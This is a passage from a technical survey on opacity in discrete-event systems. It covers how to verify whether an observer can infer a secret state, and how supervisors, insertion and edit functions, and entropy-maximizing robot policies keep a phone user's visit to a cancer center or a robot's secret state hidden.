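| 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | – | – |
| 6 | – | – | – | 4, 7 |

The designer now looks for an estimate that lies entirely inside the secret set. The last row of the table contains such an estimate, so the campus is not current-state opaque. Tracing the table backward gives c, d, d as the shortest sequence that reveals the secret.

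After a single query, at least three places are always possible, so the anonymizer protects someone who uses the service once, but it does not protect someone who keeps using it while walking around. Wu makes this point with a stricter requirement, current-state anonymity, which says the server must never be able to narrow the user's position to a single place, secret or not.

The result depends on which places are secret. Place 6 is the only one that ever appears alone, so the campus would pass if any other single place were the secret. If 4 and 7 were both secret because each had a clinic, the campus would fail after c, d. The server could then infer that the user was at one of the clinics, though not which one.

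The result also assumes that there is only one server. Wu considers several observers who pool their estimates through a coordinator. If one service has narrowed a user's position to 4 or 6 and another to 6 or 7, neither estimate alone shows that the user is at position 6, the Cancer Center, but combining them does.

### Translating one notion into another

The observer automaton tests current-state opacity directly, and designers can often test the other notions by changing the model. Current-state opacity is a special case of language-based opacity, because being at 6 now is the same as having completed a run that ends at 6. To test language-based opacity with the observer automaton, the designer adds a record of the run's progress to the state, as in the robot tasks with several stages.

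For initial-state opacity, the designer adds the starting place to the state. Each state is then a pair, (start, current place), and the pairs that start at 6 are secret. After d, c, the estimate consists of (6, 3) and (6, 5), both secret.

The test for infinite-step opacity is less obvious, because the secret could be a visit at any time. One solution is to add a second and third copy of the campus to the model, along with an artificial event that can occur once, at any moment. If the user is at 6 when the event occurs, the run continues in the second copy, where every place counts as secret. Otherwise, it continues in the third, where none does. Suppose the event occurs between c and d. The estimate after c was 3, 4, 5, 6, so it now contains 6 in the second copy and 3, 4 and 5 in the third. None of those three places can send d, so after d the estimate contains only places in the second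 copy, which means that the user was certainly at 6 when the event occurred. The enlarged model has 24 states instead of eight.

Wu and Lafortune (2013) showed how to translate between the current-state, initial-and-final-state and language-based notions of opacity. They also covered initial-state opacity, but only for prefix-closed languages, which contain every initial part of each of their runs. *Comparing the Notions of Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* (Balun and Masopust, 2021) shows that all six notions can be translated into one another in polynomial time, so a proof that one of them is hard to verify applies to the rest.

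### Working backward from later queries

Translation sometimes takes more computation than other methods. Pairing each state with a starting place turns eight states into as many as 64 pairs, which have 2⁶⁴ subsets. Wu reverses the automaton instead, which lowers the bound on the number of estimates for n states from 2 to the power n² to 2ⁿ, or 256 for the campus.

For the queries d, c, the designer works backward, beginning with all eight places. The user must have been at 4 or 5 to send c. Of the places in region D, only 6 leads to 4 or 5, so the user started at 6.

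For K-step and infinite-step opacity, *A new approach for the verification of infinite-step and K-step opacity* (Yin and Lafortune, 2017) combines the two directions in a two-way observer. To find where the user was at some past moment, the designer follows the earlier queries forward and undoes the later ones. The user must have been at a place that appears in both estimates. After c, the forward estimate is 3, 4, 5, 6. Undoing a later d gives 6, 7. Only 6 is in both, which confirms that c, d violates 1-step opacity.

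The campus has 12 forward estimates and 13 backward ones, giving 156 pairs. In nine of these pairs, the two estimates share only location 6, and each such pair is a way for the server to discover a visit there. To test K-step opacity, the designer goes back at most K queries.

An earlier method kept track of the last K estimates. *Verification of infinite-step and K-step opacity Using Petri Nets* (2019) gives its complexity as proportional to (m + 1)ᴷ · m · 2ⁿ, where m is the number of observable events. For the campus with K = 10, this expression equals ten billion. A two-way observer has at most 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ pairs regardless of K, which is 65,536 for the campus.

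A newer technique, concurrent composition, can reduce this further. The designer follows the set of non-secret alternatives alongside one secret run at a time, instead of every secret possibility. If the alternatives run out while the secret run can continue, the server has discovered the secret. The technique requires at most n × 2ⁿ combinations, or 2,048 for the campus.

In *Verification of K- and Infinite-Step Strong/Weak Anonymity Using Concurrent Compositions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the technique to test whether an observer can ever determine a system's exact current or past state. They consider two ways of hiding who performed an action. Suppose Ann donates anonymously, then Bob, then Ann again. The stronger method makes all three donations look identical to the observer, while the weaker one reveals that the first and third came from the same person, but not who. Many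 services that replace names with fixed pseudonyms offer only the weaker kind of anonymity.

### How hard verification can become

Eight places have 255 nonempty subsets, but only twelve of them arise as estimates on the campus. Other systems come much closer to the maximum. Suppose a user stays at home while sending queries x and y, but after any x may instead set off along a row of 30 places, moving one place with each later query. The user could be at the fifth place exactly when the fifth most recent query was an x, and likewise for every other place in the row. Each pattern of the last 30 queries therefore produces a different estimate, so this system with 31 places has 2³⁰ estimates, or more than a billion.

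The designer can look for a violation without storing every estimate, by guessing the queries one at a time and remembering only the current estimate, which takes one bit per place. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) use this idea to show that polynomial memory is enough to decide opacity. They also show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable with polynomial memory. No known algorithm solves a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time. Yin attributes the difficulty to the form of the question, which is whether for every secret run there exists a non-secret run that looks the same.

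The problem becomes harder still when a system has several interacting parts. Ten phones that each move among eight places have 8¹⁰ joint states, again more than a billion, before counting any of the designer's estimates. Yin reports that verification for such modular systems can be EXPSPACE-hard, so in the worst case even the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the description. But he notes that researchers know much less about how long verification takes in practice, though the campus example is an easy case.

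### Systems with counters and clocks

Some systems have infinitely many states, and there may be no algorithm that can test them for opacity. Jeremy Bryans and colleagues first studied opacity in Petri nets, which represent a system's state by the number of tokens in each of several locations. A Petri net could model a phone that stores unsent queries, with one token for each query. Since the number of tokens can grow without limit, the subset construction may keep producing new estimates forever. Yin reports that opacity is undecidable for Petri nets in general, which means no algorithm can give the right answer for every net. Researchers can still verify many particular nets by using their structure.

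Opacity is also hard to test when the server can observe timing. A timed automaton has clocks that measure real-valued time and determine which moves are possible. If the server sees the exact time of every query, opacity is undecidable. If it sees only how long the whole run lasted, opacity is decidable, but Dépernet and Lefaucheux (2026) prove in *Execution-Time Opacity in (Controllable) Timed Automata is Hard* that the problem is coNEXPTIME-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm.

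They distinguish weak and full versions of this kind of opacity. In the weak version, every duration of a run that visits a secret location must also be possible for a run that does not. The full version also requires the reverse. In one of their examples, secret runs last strictly between 0 and 1 time units, while other runs can last from 0 to 1 inclusive. This system is weakly but not fully opaque, because an observer who sees a run of exactly 1 unit can tell that the user did not visit the secret location.

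Even when opacity is decidable, testing it can require a large automaton. The algorithm in *New Insights into the Decidability of Opacity in Timed Automata* (2025) first divides possible clock values into a finite number of regions. For eight places and three clocks, each compared with numbers no larger than 10, the resulting automaton has at most about 4 million states. The algorithm then has to make this automaton deterministic, which can increase its size exponentially.

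Another approach is to check a system over only a limited period. *Execution-Time Opacity Logic* (2026) tests a verification program on standard examples, including models of web privacy and a coffee machine, with a limit of 20 time units. A system that passes could still reveal its secret after that limit. The running time depends partly on the structure of the model and the property, so the number of states alone does not predict it.

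### Opaque, but 99% certain

Suppose the secret is place 7, which passes the test for current-state opacity because it never appears alone in an estimate, and that people who leave place 6 go to 7 in 99% of cases and to 4 otherwise. The queries c, d reveal to the server that the user has just left 6, so given those queries, the probability that the user is now at 7 is 99%. The campus still counts as opaque because the user might be at 4.

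Shi and colleagues use the same percentages to argue that a yes-or-no test is often inadequate for systems that involve chance. In the campus example, the server's remaining uncertainty after c, d is only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if the two places were equally likely. The test can also be too strict. The campus fails the test when the secret is place 6, even if only one user in a million sends c, d, d.

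*Ensuring Privacy in Location-Based Services: A Model-based Approach* (2020) instead models the user's movements as an MDP and limits the probability that the server can assign to the user's current location. Such limits can be harder to verify than ordinary opacity because a server that tracks probabilities can reach infinitely many probability distributions over the user's location, while the campus example has only twelve estimates. Yin notes that this often makes it undecidable whether the probability of a secret stays below a given threshold after every possible observation.

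## Protecting the secret location: disabling, inserting and editing events

After the queries c, d, d, the server can infer that the phone user is at place 6, the Cancer Center. A designer can prevent this leak by stopping the revealing run or by changing what the server receives. A disabling supervisor forbids certain events. An insertion function adds fictitious events to the output, and an edit function can also erase or replace genuine ones. All three methods can keep the server from ever determining that the user is currently at 6, but they have very different drawbacks for the user.

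### Forbidding the revealing query

An event is controllable if the disabling supervisor can prevent it, and observable to a party if that party sees it happen. *Optimal Synthesis of Opacity-Enforcing Supervisors for Qualitative and Quantitative Specifications* (2021) states the usual aim, which is for the disabling supervisor to be maximally permissive, leaving the system as much freedom as opacity allows.

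Suppose the disabling supervisor sees the same queries as the server and can block any of them. The model treats a query and the move that follows it as one event, so blocking the query also keeps the user in place, which is more realistic for a delivery robot than for a pedestrian. The designer first deletes every estimate that contains only secret places from the observer automaton. The designer then deletes any estimate from which an uncontrollable query leads to a deleted one, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

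If d is controllable, the disabling supervisor has to remove only the estimate {6}. It blocks d whenever the server's estimate is {4, 7} and allows everything else, so eleven of the twelve estimates remain. No solution is more permissive, because every sequence this supervisor blocks would have revealed the secret.

If d is uncontrollable, perhaps because the app must always transmit queries from the hospital's region, the disabling supervisor has to act earlier. The estimate {4, 7} is now dangerous, and so are {3, 4, 5, 6} and {4, 6}, which lead to it through d. The supervisor must refuse c as a first query and again whenever the estimate is {3, 5}, which leaves eight estimates. If c is also uncontrollable, there is no solution, because c, d, d can occur before the supervisor can intervene. Marchand, Darondeau and colleagues (2013), in *Supervisory Control for Opacity and other analysis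 problematics*, list as a general condition that the secret must already be opaque when only uncontrollable events occur.

Each place on this campus has only one query, so every refusal strands someone. The optimal solution strands people at place 7 if they arrived via c, d.

Infinite-step opacity is stricter and requires the disabling supervisor to hide past visits to 6 as well. A d immediately after a c, or a c immediately after a d, shows that the user has just left 6. The disabling supervisor must therefore block both sequences, which cuts off the hospital's region from the rest of the campus.

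### What the observer knows about the control

Knowing about this disabling supervisor would not change the server's estimates. The supervisor bases each decision only on the queries so far, so it either keeps all the runs that produce a given query sequence or removes them all.

This changes when the disabling supervisor observes more than the server. Suppose it observes exact positions and, besides blocking d as before, closes the path from 5 to 4 because of building work. After the queries d, c, c, a server without information about the closure can only narrow the user's position to 4 or 6. A server with that information can rule out 4 and infer that the user is at 6, because the closure removed the harmless run that produced the same queries as the secret one.

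*Supervisory Control for Opacity* (Dubreil, Darondeau and Marchand, 2010) gives an algorithm for the most permissive controller. Earlier algorithms required that the events the observer sees include all the events the controller can disable, or the reverse. This algorithm drops that requirement but still assumes that the controller sees everything the observer sees.

Without such an assumption, the problem becomes very hard. An observer that knows the control policy rules out the runs the policy forbids, so its estimates depend on decisions the designer has not yet made. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* that the general case, in which each party may see events that the other misses, has been open for almost 20 years. If the observer knows nothing about the policy, its estimates come from the original model alone,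 and researchers have completely solved this case for finite systems.

Cui and colleagues solve an intermediate case, in which the observer does not know the policy in advance but overhears each control decision as the disabling supervisor issues it. This might happen when commands travel over an insecure network. The commands themselves can leak information. If the disabling supervisor sees exact positions and sends "block d" only when the user is at 7, anyone who overhears the command learns where the user is. The algorithm tracks what the disabling supervisor can infer about the observer's knowledge, and treats the design as a game in which the observer must never become certain that the user is in a secret state. It finds a solution whenever one exists, whatever each party can see or control.

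Cui and colleagues also prove that their case is equivalent to the one in which the policy is fully known when the observer sees everything the disabling supervisor sees. Their algorithm therefore also solves that part of the older problem, even if the supervisor cannot observe all the events it can disable.

In *Concurrent Secrets*, Badouel, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2007) consider several observers who each try to discover a different secret and know the control fully. They prove that an optimal control always exists but is generally not regular, in which case no finite automaton can implement it.

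Randomness can help a disabling supervisor. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control using Non-deterministic Supervisors* (2020) gives an example of a system that no deterministic supervisor can make opaque, but that a supervisor choosing unpredictably among its decisions can. However, Yin reports that the structure the designer has to search can grow doubly exponentially, because the disabling supervisor must estimate the observer's estimate.

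### Adding queries that nobody sent

A location service cannot stop people from moving, and its users expect it to accept every query. For such systems, *Synthesis of insertion functions for enforcement of opacity security properties* (Wu and Lafortune, 2014) proposes a program that sits between the system and the observer. The program passes on every genuine event but may insert fictitious events before it that the observer cannot tell from genuine ones.

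The designer finds an insertion function by solving a game between the system and the function. Each position in the game pairs the estimate the server forms from the output it receives with the estimate it would form from the genuine queries alone. The system moves by producing any query that is possible given the genuine estimate, and the function replies by inserting zero or more fictitious queries before it. Every query in the output must be possible under the server's estimate, and that estimate must never become {6}. The designer deletes positions where the function has no legal reply, then the replies that lead to them, and repeats this until the function always has a legal reply. Wu and Lafortune call the result the All Insertion Structure. It contains every insertion function that works, so if it is empty, none exists.

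On the campus, the function can pass c and d unchanged, which brings the server's estimate to {4, 7}. If the user then sends another d, the function inserts two fictitious c's before it. The server's estimate moves to {3, 5}, then to {4, 6}, and returns to {4, 7} after the genuine d. From the sequence c, d, c, c, d, the server infers that the user walked from 6 through 4 and 5, returned to 6 and has just left again, when the user is actually at 6.

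The function has to repeat this for every further d, so someone who walks back and forth between 6 and 7 generates two false queries for almost every true one. Wu measures the cost of an insertion function by its worst-case total or its worst-case average, and shows how to minimize either one. On the campus the total has no limit, so only the average is useful. The average cannot fall below two, because once a c has appeared in the output, every d leaves the server's estimate at {4, 7}, and the shortest sequence that makes another d possible is c, c.

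Wu solved the game for the campus map in a case study, where an abstracted version of the structure has 84 states. *Enforcement of opacity by public and private insertion functions* (Ji, Wu and Lafortune, 2018) gives general bounds on the structure's size and the time to build it. With n estimates and m kinds of query, the structure has at most (m + 1)n² states, or 720 for the twelve estimates and four kinds of query here. The time to build it grows at most as n⁶, which is about 3 million for twelve estimates and would be about 275 trillion if all 255 possible estimates arose.

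An insertion function cannot always protect the secret. Suppose places 4 and 7 are both secret, so the estimate {4, 7} must be avoided. Once a c has appeared in the output, every later d produces that estimate, whatever the function inserts before it. No insertion function can therefore protect a user who sends c and then d. *Extended Insertion Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (Li, Hadjicostis and Li, 2020) protects a wider class of systems by also allowing insertions after a genuine event. This does not help here, because the server reaches the estimate {4, 7} as soon as the d arrives.

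### When the observer knows the function

Ji and colleagues call an insertion function privately safe if every output looks like a safe sequence, meaning one that never reveals the secret. An observer who doesn't know about the function then has no reason to suspect anything. But observers may learn about it by studying the output for a long time or by running the same design algorithm. The function is publicly safe if every output could also have come from a safe sequence of genuine events.

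The campus function passes both tests. It changes only sequences that would reveal the secret, so it leaves a genuine c, d, c, c, d unaltered. A server that knows the function and receives c, d, c, c, d cannot tell whether the user's original sequence was c, d, c, c, d or c, d, d.

This protection would fail if the designer also inserted two extra c's before the last query of a genuine c, d, c, c, d, to protect people who really did go back to the hospital. Every output would still look harmless to a server that does not know the function. But a server that knows it and receives c, d, c, c, d can infer that a genuine one would have arrived with the extra c's, so the user must have sent c, d, d and is at 6. Ji and colleagues give a similar example and fix it by making the secret and harmless runs share one output.

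Public safety does not guarantee private safety either. Suppose a function inserts c, d before the first query of any user who starts with d. An informed server that sees c, d, d can then no longer conclude that the user is at 6, but an uninformed server still would, and would be right about some of these users. Ji and colleagues therefore require both properties.

They also propose a greedy rule for achieving both, which inserts nothing wherever the game permits it and otherwise inserts the longest available sequence without loops. From this they conclude that a function with both properties exists whenever a privately safe one does. Their proof has a gap because it assumes that if a privately safe function exists, some safe sequences can never continue into an unsafe one. The campus has a privately safe function but no such sequences, since any user can still walk to 6 and send c, d, d.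 The greedy rule happens to produce that same function, which is publicly safe simply because it leaves every safe sequence unchanged. For other systems with loops, a designer should test the result of the greedy rule directly. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) have since returned to these functions in *Opacity Enforcement via Greedy Privately-and-Publicly Known Insertion Functions*.

Even a publicly safe function may protect very little if the observer takes probabilities into account. Suppose again that 99% of people who leave 6 go to 7. An informed server that receives c, d, c, c, d knows that the user was at 6 before the first d. If the user then went to 7, the next query had to be another d, which produces this output. If the user went to 4, the user had to make two particular moves to produce the same output. The server can therefore be at least 99% sure that the user is at 6.

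### Erasing and replacing queries

An edit function has more options than an insertion function because it need not pass on every genuine event. The simplest one for the campus erases every d. The server then never receives a query from the hospital's region, and every sequence it receives is one that some user could have sent without going there. This works even when 4 and 7 are the secret places, a case in which every insertion function fails. It also hides past visits to 6. No insertion function can do this on the campus, because it has to pass on both c and d, and an output that moves from c to d always shows a visit to 6.

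The drawback is that the user gets no answers near the hospital. Replacing each d with a c would at least bring answers about the neighboring region, but the false sequence has to remain believable. A user who walks through locations 3, 4, 5, 6, 4 and 3, in that order, sends b, c, c, d, c, b. With the d replaced, the server receives b, c, c, c, c, b, which no walk on the campus can produce. The function would have to insert another c before the last b.

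An edit function is harder to design when the observer knows it. In *Opacity Enforcement Using Nondeterministic Publicly Known Edit Functions*, Ji, Yin and Lafortune (2019) show that choosing edits at random can help. Suppose one harmless run must cover for two secret runs, and the function can disguise the first secret run only as x and the second only as y. A deterministic function always turns the harmless run into the same output, say x, so an observer who sees y knows that the second secret run occurred. A random function can turn the harmless run into either x or y, so an observer who sees either output cannot rule out the harmless run.

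To find such a function, they add a third player to the game, which announces the next event so that the edit function can respond before the event takes effect. Private safety only requires checking the positions of this game, whose number grows at most as n³ for n estimates. For public safety, the designer also has to compare whole sequences, since two runs can reach the same position with different outputs. The method therefore unfolds the game into a tree, whose size is bounded by n to the power 3(n³ + 1). With the campus's twelve estimates, n³ is 1,728, while the bound for the tree has more than 5,000 digits. This is a worst case, but it explains why researchers are still working on the problem. Liu and Hadjicostis (2025) offer a better method in *Improved Synthesis of Nondeterministic Publicly Known Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement*.

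The campus examples also assume that the phone and the server see the same events. *Opacity Enforcement by Edit Functions Under Incomparable Observations* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies edit functions for defenders who miss some of what the observer sees and therefore cannot always tell what the observer believes.

### What each repair costs the user

The table compares four ways to protect place 6, the last of which combines insertion with erasure. When the user sends c, d and then a second d, the function erases the second d and sends a fictitious c in its place. When the user sends a third d, the function inserts another c before it and lets the d through, and then the cycle repeats. "Repeated d" means any d after the first in such a run.

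| Repair | Lost movement | Fictitious queries | Queries without an answer | Hides past visits to 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block d when the estimate is {4, 7} | Some users cannot leave 7 | None | The blocked ones | No |
| Insert c, c | None | Two for each repeated d | None | No |
| Erase every d | None | None | All from the hospital's region | Yes |
| Insert one c and erase every second repeated d | None | One for each repeated d | Half of the repeated d's | No |

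Opacity alone does not determine which of these is best, because that depends on what the service is for. Wu, Raman and colleagues (2016) therefore make usefulness a formal requirement alongside privacy in *Obfuscator Synthesis for Privacy and Utility*, and look for an obfuscation policy guaranteed to satisfy both. On the campus, a designer might require that the phone send at most one fictitious query for each genuine one. No insertion function can then protect place 6, because a repeated d needs two fictitious queries. If the designer also requires an answer to at least half of the queries from the hospital's region, the phone cannot erase every d either, but the mixed function still meets both requirements. Fictitious queries also drain the phone's battery, and Ji, Yin and Lafortune (2019) design insertion functions for location services subject to energy limits.

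False output does less harm if the intended recipient can undo it. The phone knows which queries it made up, so it can discard their answers. In other systems, the recipient is a separate machine that needs accurate data while an eavesdropper listens on the same network. Wintenberg, Blischke and colleagues, in *A Dynamic Obfuscation Framework for Security and Utility*, design obfuscation that informs the recipient and misleads the eavesdropper. The system and the recipient must agree on a code in advance, and the privacy guarantee must hold against anyone who doesn't know the code.

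Disabling and obfuscation can also be combined, and Yin notes that this may succeed where neither is enough alone. Wintenberg, Ozay and Lafortune (2025), in *Integrating Obfuscation and Control for Privacy*, treat the two as a single design problem for networked systems, whose components must exchange enough information to operate correctly. For example, a building's controllers may need to know which rooms are occupied to heat them, but an eavesdropper could use the same messages to learn where people are.

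## A robot that hides whether it reached a secret state

Yes-or-no opacity ignores how likely each run is. When chance affects a robot's movements or the sensors watching it, a designer can instead measure how often a run reveals the secret, or how uncertain the observer remains on average.

### How often a run proves the secret

*Probabilistic Opacity for Markov Decision Processes* (Bérard, Chatterjee and Sznajder, 2014) defines the probabilistic disclosure of an MDP as the highest probability, over all policies, that a run's observations prove the secret is true. Taking the highest probability amounts to assuming that whoever chooses the actions is helping the observer.

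In the three-state system with the red and blue sensors, the secret is that the run ends in q1, and only an R proves it. An agent that waits one step before leaving q0 gives the red sensor one chance to detect it, so an R appears with probability 0.25. An agent that leaves at once gives the sensor two chances, which raises the probability to 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, the disclosure for runs of two steps. If runs never ended, the sensor would eventually detect every agent in q1, and the disclosure would be 0.5.

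Bérard and colleagues study such infinite runs. If the party choosing the actions sees every state, an algorithm can compute the disclosure in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, though exponential in the size of the automaton that describes the secret. Another automaton can recognize the set of runs that prove the secret, so this is the standard problem of finding the highest probability with which an MDP can satisfy a specification.

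If that party sees the states only partially, no algorithm can compute the disclosure in general, or even decide whether it exceeds a given threshold. To prove this, Bérard and colleagues make two copies of a partially observed system with a goal. A hidden coin toss decides which copy the run takes place in. Every run in the second copy is secret, but a run in the first is secret only if it meets the goal. The observer sees everything except which copy the run is in, so the observer can be sure a run is secret exactly when it meets the goal, because only then would it be secret in both copies. The disclosure therefore equals the highest probability of meeting the goal, which earlier work had shown to be uncomputable.

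If the policies have finite memory, an algorithm can still decide whether one of them reveals the secret with probability one, and whether all of them reveal it with probability zero. Both problems are EXPTIME-complete, so neither has a polynomial-time algorithm. The undecidability also disappears if the runs have a fixed length, as they do in the rest of this section.

*Probabilistic Disclosure*, by Bérard, Haddad and Lefaucheux, compares maximizing disclosure with minimizing it, the goal of an agent with something to hide. But disclosure counts only the runs that leave the observer certain, so a run that leaves the observer 99% sure adds nothing.

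### Three secrets

*Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Bu and Fu, 2024) introduced a method that avoids this problem by maximizing the conditional entropy of the secret given the observer's readings. The agent sees every state, while its informed observer sees only noisy readings. The agent must still achieve a minimum expected reward. Shi and colleagues extended the method in 2025.

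There are three versions of the problem, which differ in what the agent hides:

- In last-state opacity, the secret is whether the run ends in a given set of states. It has two values, so the entropy is at most 1 bit.
- In initial-state opacity, the secret is exactly where the run started. Chance picks the starting state from a distribution that the observer knows.
- In language-based opacity, the secret is how far the agent has got with a task written in temporal logic. Adding a record of this progress to the state turns the problem into one of hiding the last state.

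Conditional entropy treats both answers to a yes-or-no secret alike. In the three-state system, observing a B reveals that the agent is not in q1, which is a leak under conditional entropy but not under disclosure. Disclosure might be the more reasonable measure for an agent that only needs to hide when it is in q1.

### The value of waiting

Shi and colleagues use the three-state system to show that memory helps, as it did for the intruder in the coin example. Since an R or a B settles the matter, all the remaining uncertainty comes from runs with three blank readings:

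H(secret | readings) = P(NNN) · h(p),

where p is the probability the observer gives to q1 after NNN, and h(p) is again the entropy of a coin with bias p. If a Markov policy waits in q0 with probability w at each step, then

P(NNN) = w²/2 + w/4 + 1/4,

and the probability of getting NNN and ending in q1 is (1 + w − 2w²)/8. The entropy is highest at w = 0.555.

| What the agent does in q0 | P(NNN) | p | Entropy (bits) | Observer's error rate |
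|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at once | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Waits with probability 0.555 at each step (best Markov policy) | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Waits one step, then leaves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Waits one step, then leaves with probability 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Waiting helps because the sensors then have only one chance to detect the agent. A Markov policy cannot reliably delay leaving until the second step. The best Markov policy leaves on the first step in 45% of runs, on the second in 25%, and otherwise never leaves.

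The last row shows the highest entropy that any policy can reach here, with or without memory. An agent that sometimes stays in q0 makes NNN more common, which raises the average uncertainty even though the observer can now treat "not in q1" as more likely. But the observer guesses wrong less often than in the row above. If the agent's aim is to make the observer guess wrong, it should wait one step and then always leave.

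### Why the leak is not a sum of step costs

Most MDP methods assume that a run's total cost is the sum of its step costs. Conditional entropy is not such a sum when the observer knows the policy but cannot see the actions. Suppose the agent waits, moves to q1 and produces three blanks. Under the policy that always leaves on the second step, the observer gives q1 a probability of 50%. Under the best Markov policy, the probability for the same path and readings is 22%, because the observer allows for runs in which the agent never left. No fixed table of step costs could account for both numbers, since how much a run reveals depends on what the agent would have done in other runs.

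Shi and colleagues therefore improve the policy by small steps, for which they need the gradient of the entropy. The readings form a hidden Markov model, as they did for the intruder, and their probability is a product of matrices. For each reading o, the observable operator A_o is the matrix with entries

A_o(i, j) = P(reading o in state j) × P(moving from j to i),

where the second factor depends on the policy. If μ₀ lists the probabilities of the starting states, then the product A_oₜ ⋯ A_o₁ A_o₀ μ₀ lists, for each state, the probability of having received readings o₀ to oₜ and being in that state next.

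For a policy that waits half the time, the list for q0, q1 and q2 starts at (1, 0, 0). After the first N and the first move, it is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The second N halves the last two numbers because each sensor misses half the time. The second move then makes the list (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and the third N halves the last two numbers again, giving (0.25, 0.125, 0.125). The sum, 0.5, is the probability of NNN, and q1 accounts for a quarter of it.

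Differentiating such a product is easy. The derivative has one term for each time step, in which the derivative of that step's matrix replaces the matrix itself. The gradient of the entropy is then

∇H = Σ ∇P(z, y) · log₂(1/P(z | y)),

where the sum runs over all reading sequences y and all values z of the secret. (The formula in Shi and colleagues has another term, but it cancels when summed over z.) The logarithm measures how surprised the observer would be to learn the truth. The agent should therefore shift probability toward runs that end with the observer believing the wrong thing, and then recalculate, since the observer knows the new policy too. For the policy that waits half the time, the slope is 0.11 bits per unit of w, so the agent should wait more often. It falls to zero at 0.555.

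For initial-state opacity, the algorithm computes the probability of the readings given each possible starting state, then applies Bayes' theorem. The 2024 version gets the same quantities from the forward–backward algorithm, a standard method for hidden Markov models.

Computing the gradient exactly requires summing over every possible sequence of readings. One experiment has six possible readings at each of 13 time points, which gives up to 13 billion sequences, so the algorithm estimates the gradient from simulated runs. It enforces the reward floor with a multiplier that rises when the reward is too low, much as Ma and colleagues penalize detection.

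Unlike Ma and colleagues, Shi and colleagues prove that their search converges. If the multiplier changes slowly enough relative to the policy, the search reaches a local maximum that meets the reward floor. The proof assumes that any policy whose reward cannot be improved by small changes meets the floor. Other local maxima could be much better.

The basic algorithm searches only among Markov policies. To find a policy with memory, the designer adds the memory to the state and runs the same algorithm. In the three-state system, adding a step counter would be enough to find the policy in the last row of the table. The experiments did not use this extension.

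### What the robot can hide

Both papers test the method on a 6×6 grid. The robot can move in four directions or stay put, and slips to either side with probability 0.1. It earns a reward whenever it reaches a goal cell. Each sensor covers several cells, and the observer learns only which sensor detected the robot, if any. The 2024 grid has four sensors that detect a robot in range 90% of the time, and each run lasts 10 steps. The 2025 grid has five sensors that detect a robot in range 70% of the time. It also has walls and cells that trap the robot, and each run lasts 12 steps.

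The 2025 paper adds a test of language-based opacity on a graph with seven states, described below.

| Test | Secret | Entropy reached (bits) | Highest possible (bits) | Reward (required) | Observer's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 grid | Last state | 0.930 | 1 | 0.328 (0.3) | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| 2024 grid | Which of four corners it started from | 0.329 | 2 | 0.301 (0.3) | 0.04 to 0.16 |
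| 2025 grid | Last state | 0.888 | 1 | 0.313 (0.3) | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| 2025 grid | Which of three cells it started from | 1.01 | 1.58 | 0.311 (0.3) | 0.23 to 0.51 |
| 2025 graph | Progress on a task | 1.115 | 2 | 0.207 (0.2) | 0.384 |

The papers do not report error rates for the grids, so the table gives the range of error rates that each entropy allows. The lower limit comes from Fano's inequality, in its two-valued form for the last-state tests. The upper limit comes from a companion result that the best guess has an error rate of at most half the entropy in bits.

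The robot hides its last state well. On the 2025 grid, the readings reveal at most 1 − 0.888 = 0.112 bits about it. In sampled runs, the robot moved between the ranges of different sensors or stayed out of them. This lowered its reward because it could not remain at the goal.

Hiding the starting point is harder. On the 2024 grid, the observer can name the right corner in at least 83% of runs, because the sensors rarely miss and robots from different corners tend to set off different ones. The robot hid its starting point better on the 2025 grid, where all three starting cells are out of range and the sensors miss more often. The entropy there was very high at first, when the robot moved at random. It fell as the algorithm made the robot collect enough reward, because the robot had to pass some sensors on the way to the goal. The grids differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference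 contributed.

On the graph, the robot earns 1 for each step in state 2 and 0.1 for each step in state 4. Two other states are secret. The observer recognizes some states with certainty and watches the others through two sensors, using one randomly chosen sensor at a time. Each run lasts five steps. The robot learned to pass through the states covered by the sensors and to collect the smaller reward in state 4, because the observer always recognizes state 2.

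The task is to visit a secret state and then a goal, or just to visit a goal. This is logically equivalent to "visit a goal", which a two-state automaton could track. The automaton in the experiment has four states, presumably to record visits to the secret states as well. The measured opacity therefore depends on the designer's choice of automaton as well as on the task. Shi and colleagues give the maximum entropy as log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, but a secret with four values can have up to 2 bits of entropy, so the robot achieved 56% of the maximum rather than 70%.

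Both papers compare the method with a standard algorithm that gives the robot a bonus for choosing its actions at random. On the 2024 grid, the baseline's last-state entropy stayed below 0.4 bits for all ten sizes of bonus, and the larger bonuses pushed the reward below the required level. The baseline also fell short of the method's 0.329 bits for the starting corner. On the graph, the observer's error rate reached only about 0.2 against the baseline, compared with 0.384 against the method. Shi and colleagues chose this baseline because no other algorithm existed for their problem. The baseline does not use the sensor model, so beating it shows that random actions hide a particular secret poorly, but not that the new policies are close to the best possible.

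### When the observer sees the controls

In a related problem, the leak does become a sum of step costs. *Smoother Entropy for Active State Trajectory Estimation and Obfuscation in POMDPs* (Molloy and Nair, 2021) considers an agent that wants to hide its whole path. In a POMDP, or partially observable MDP, even the agent's controller cannot see the state. The observer sees the controller's measurements and actions. Molloy and Nair use the conditional entropy of the path given these measurements and actions. They call it the smoother entropy, after the smoothing algorithms that use a complete record to estimate past states.

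These assumptions suit a client who pays a cloud service to control a machine but does not want the service to know what the machine is doing. The client sends filtered measurements, and the service uses the client's policy to calculate the controls from them. The service is the observer, and because it also runs the controller, it sees exactly what the controller sees.

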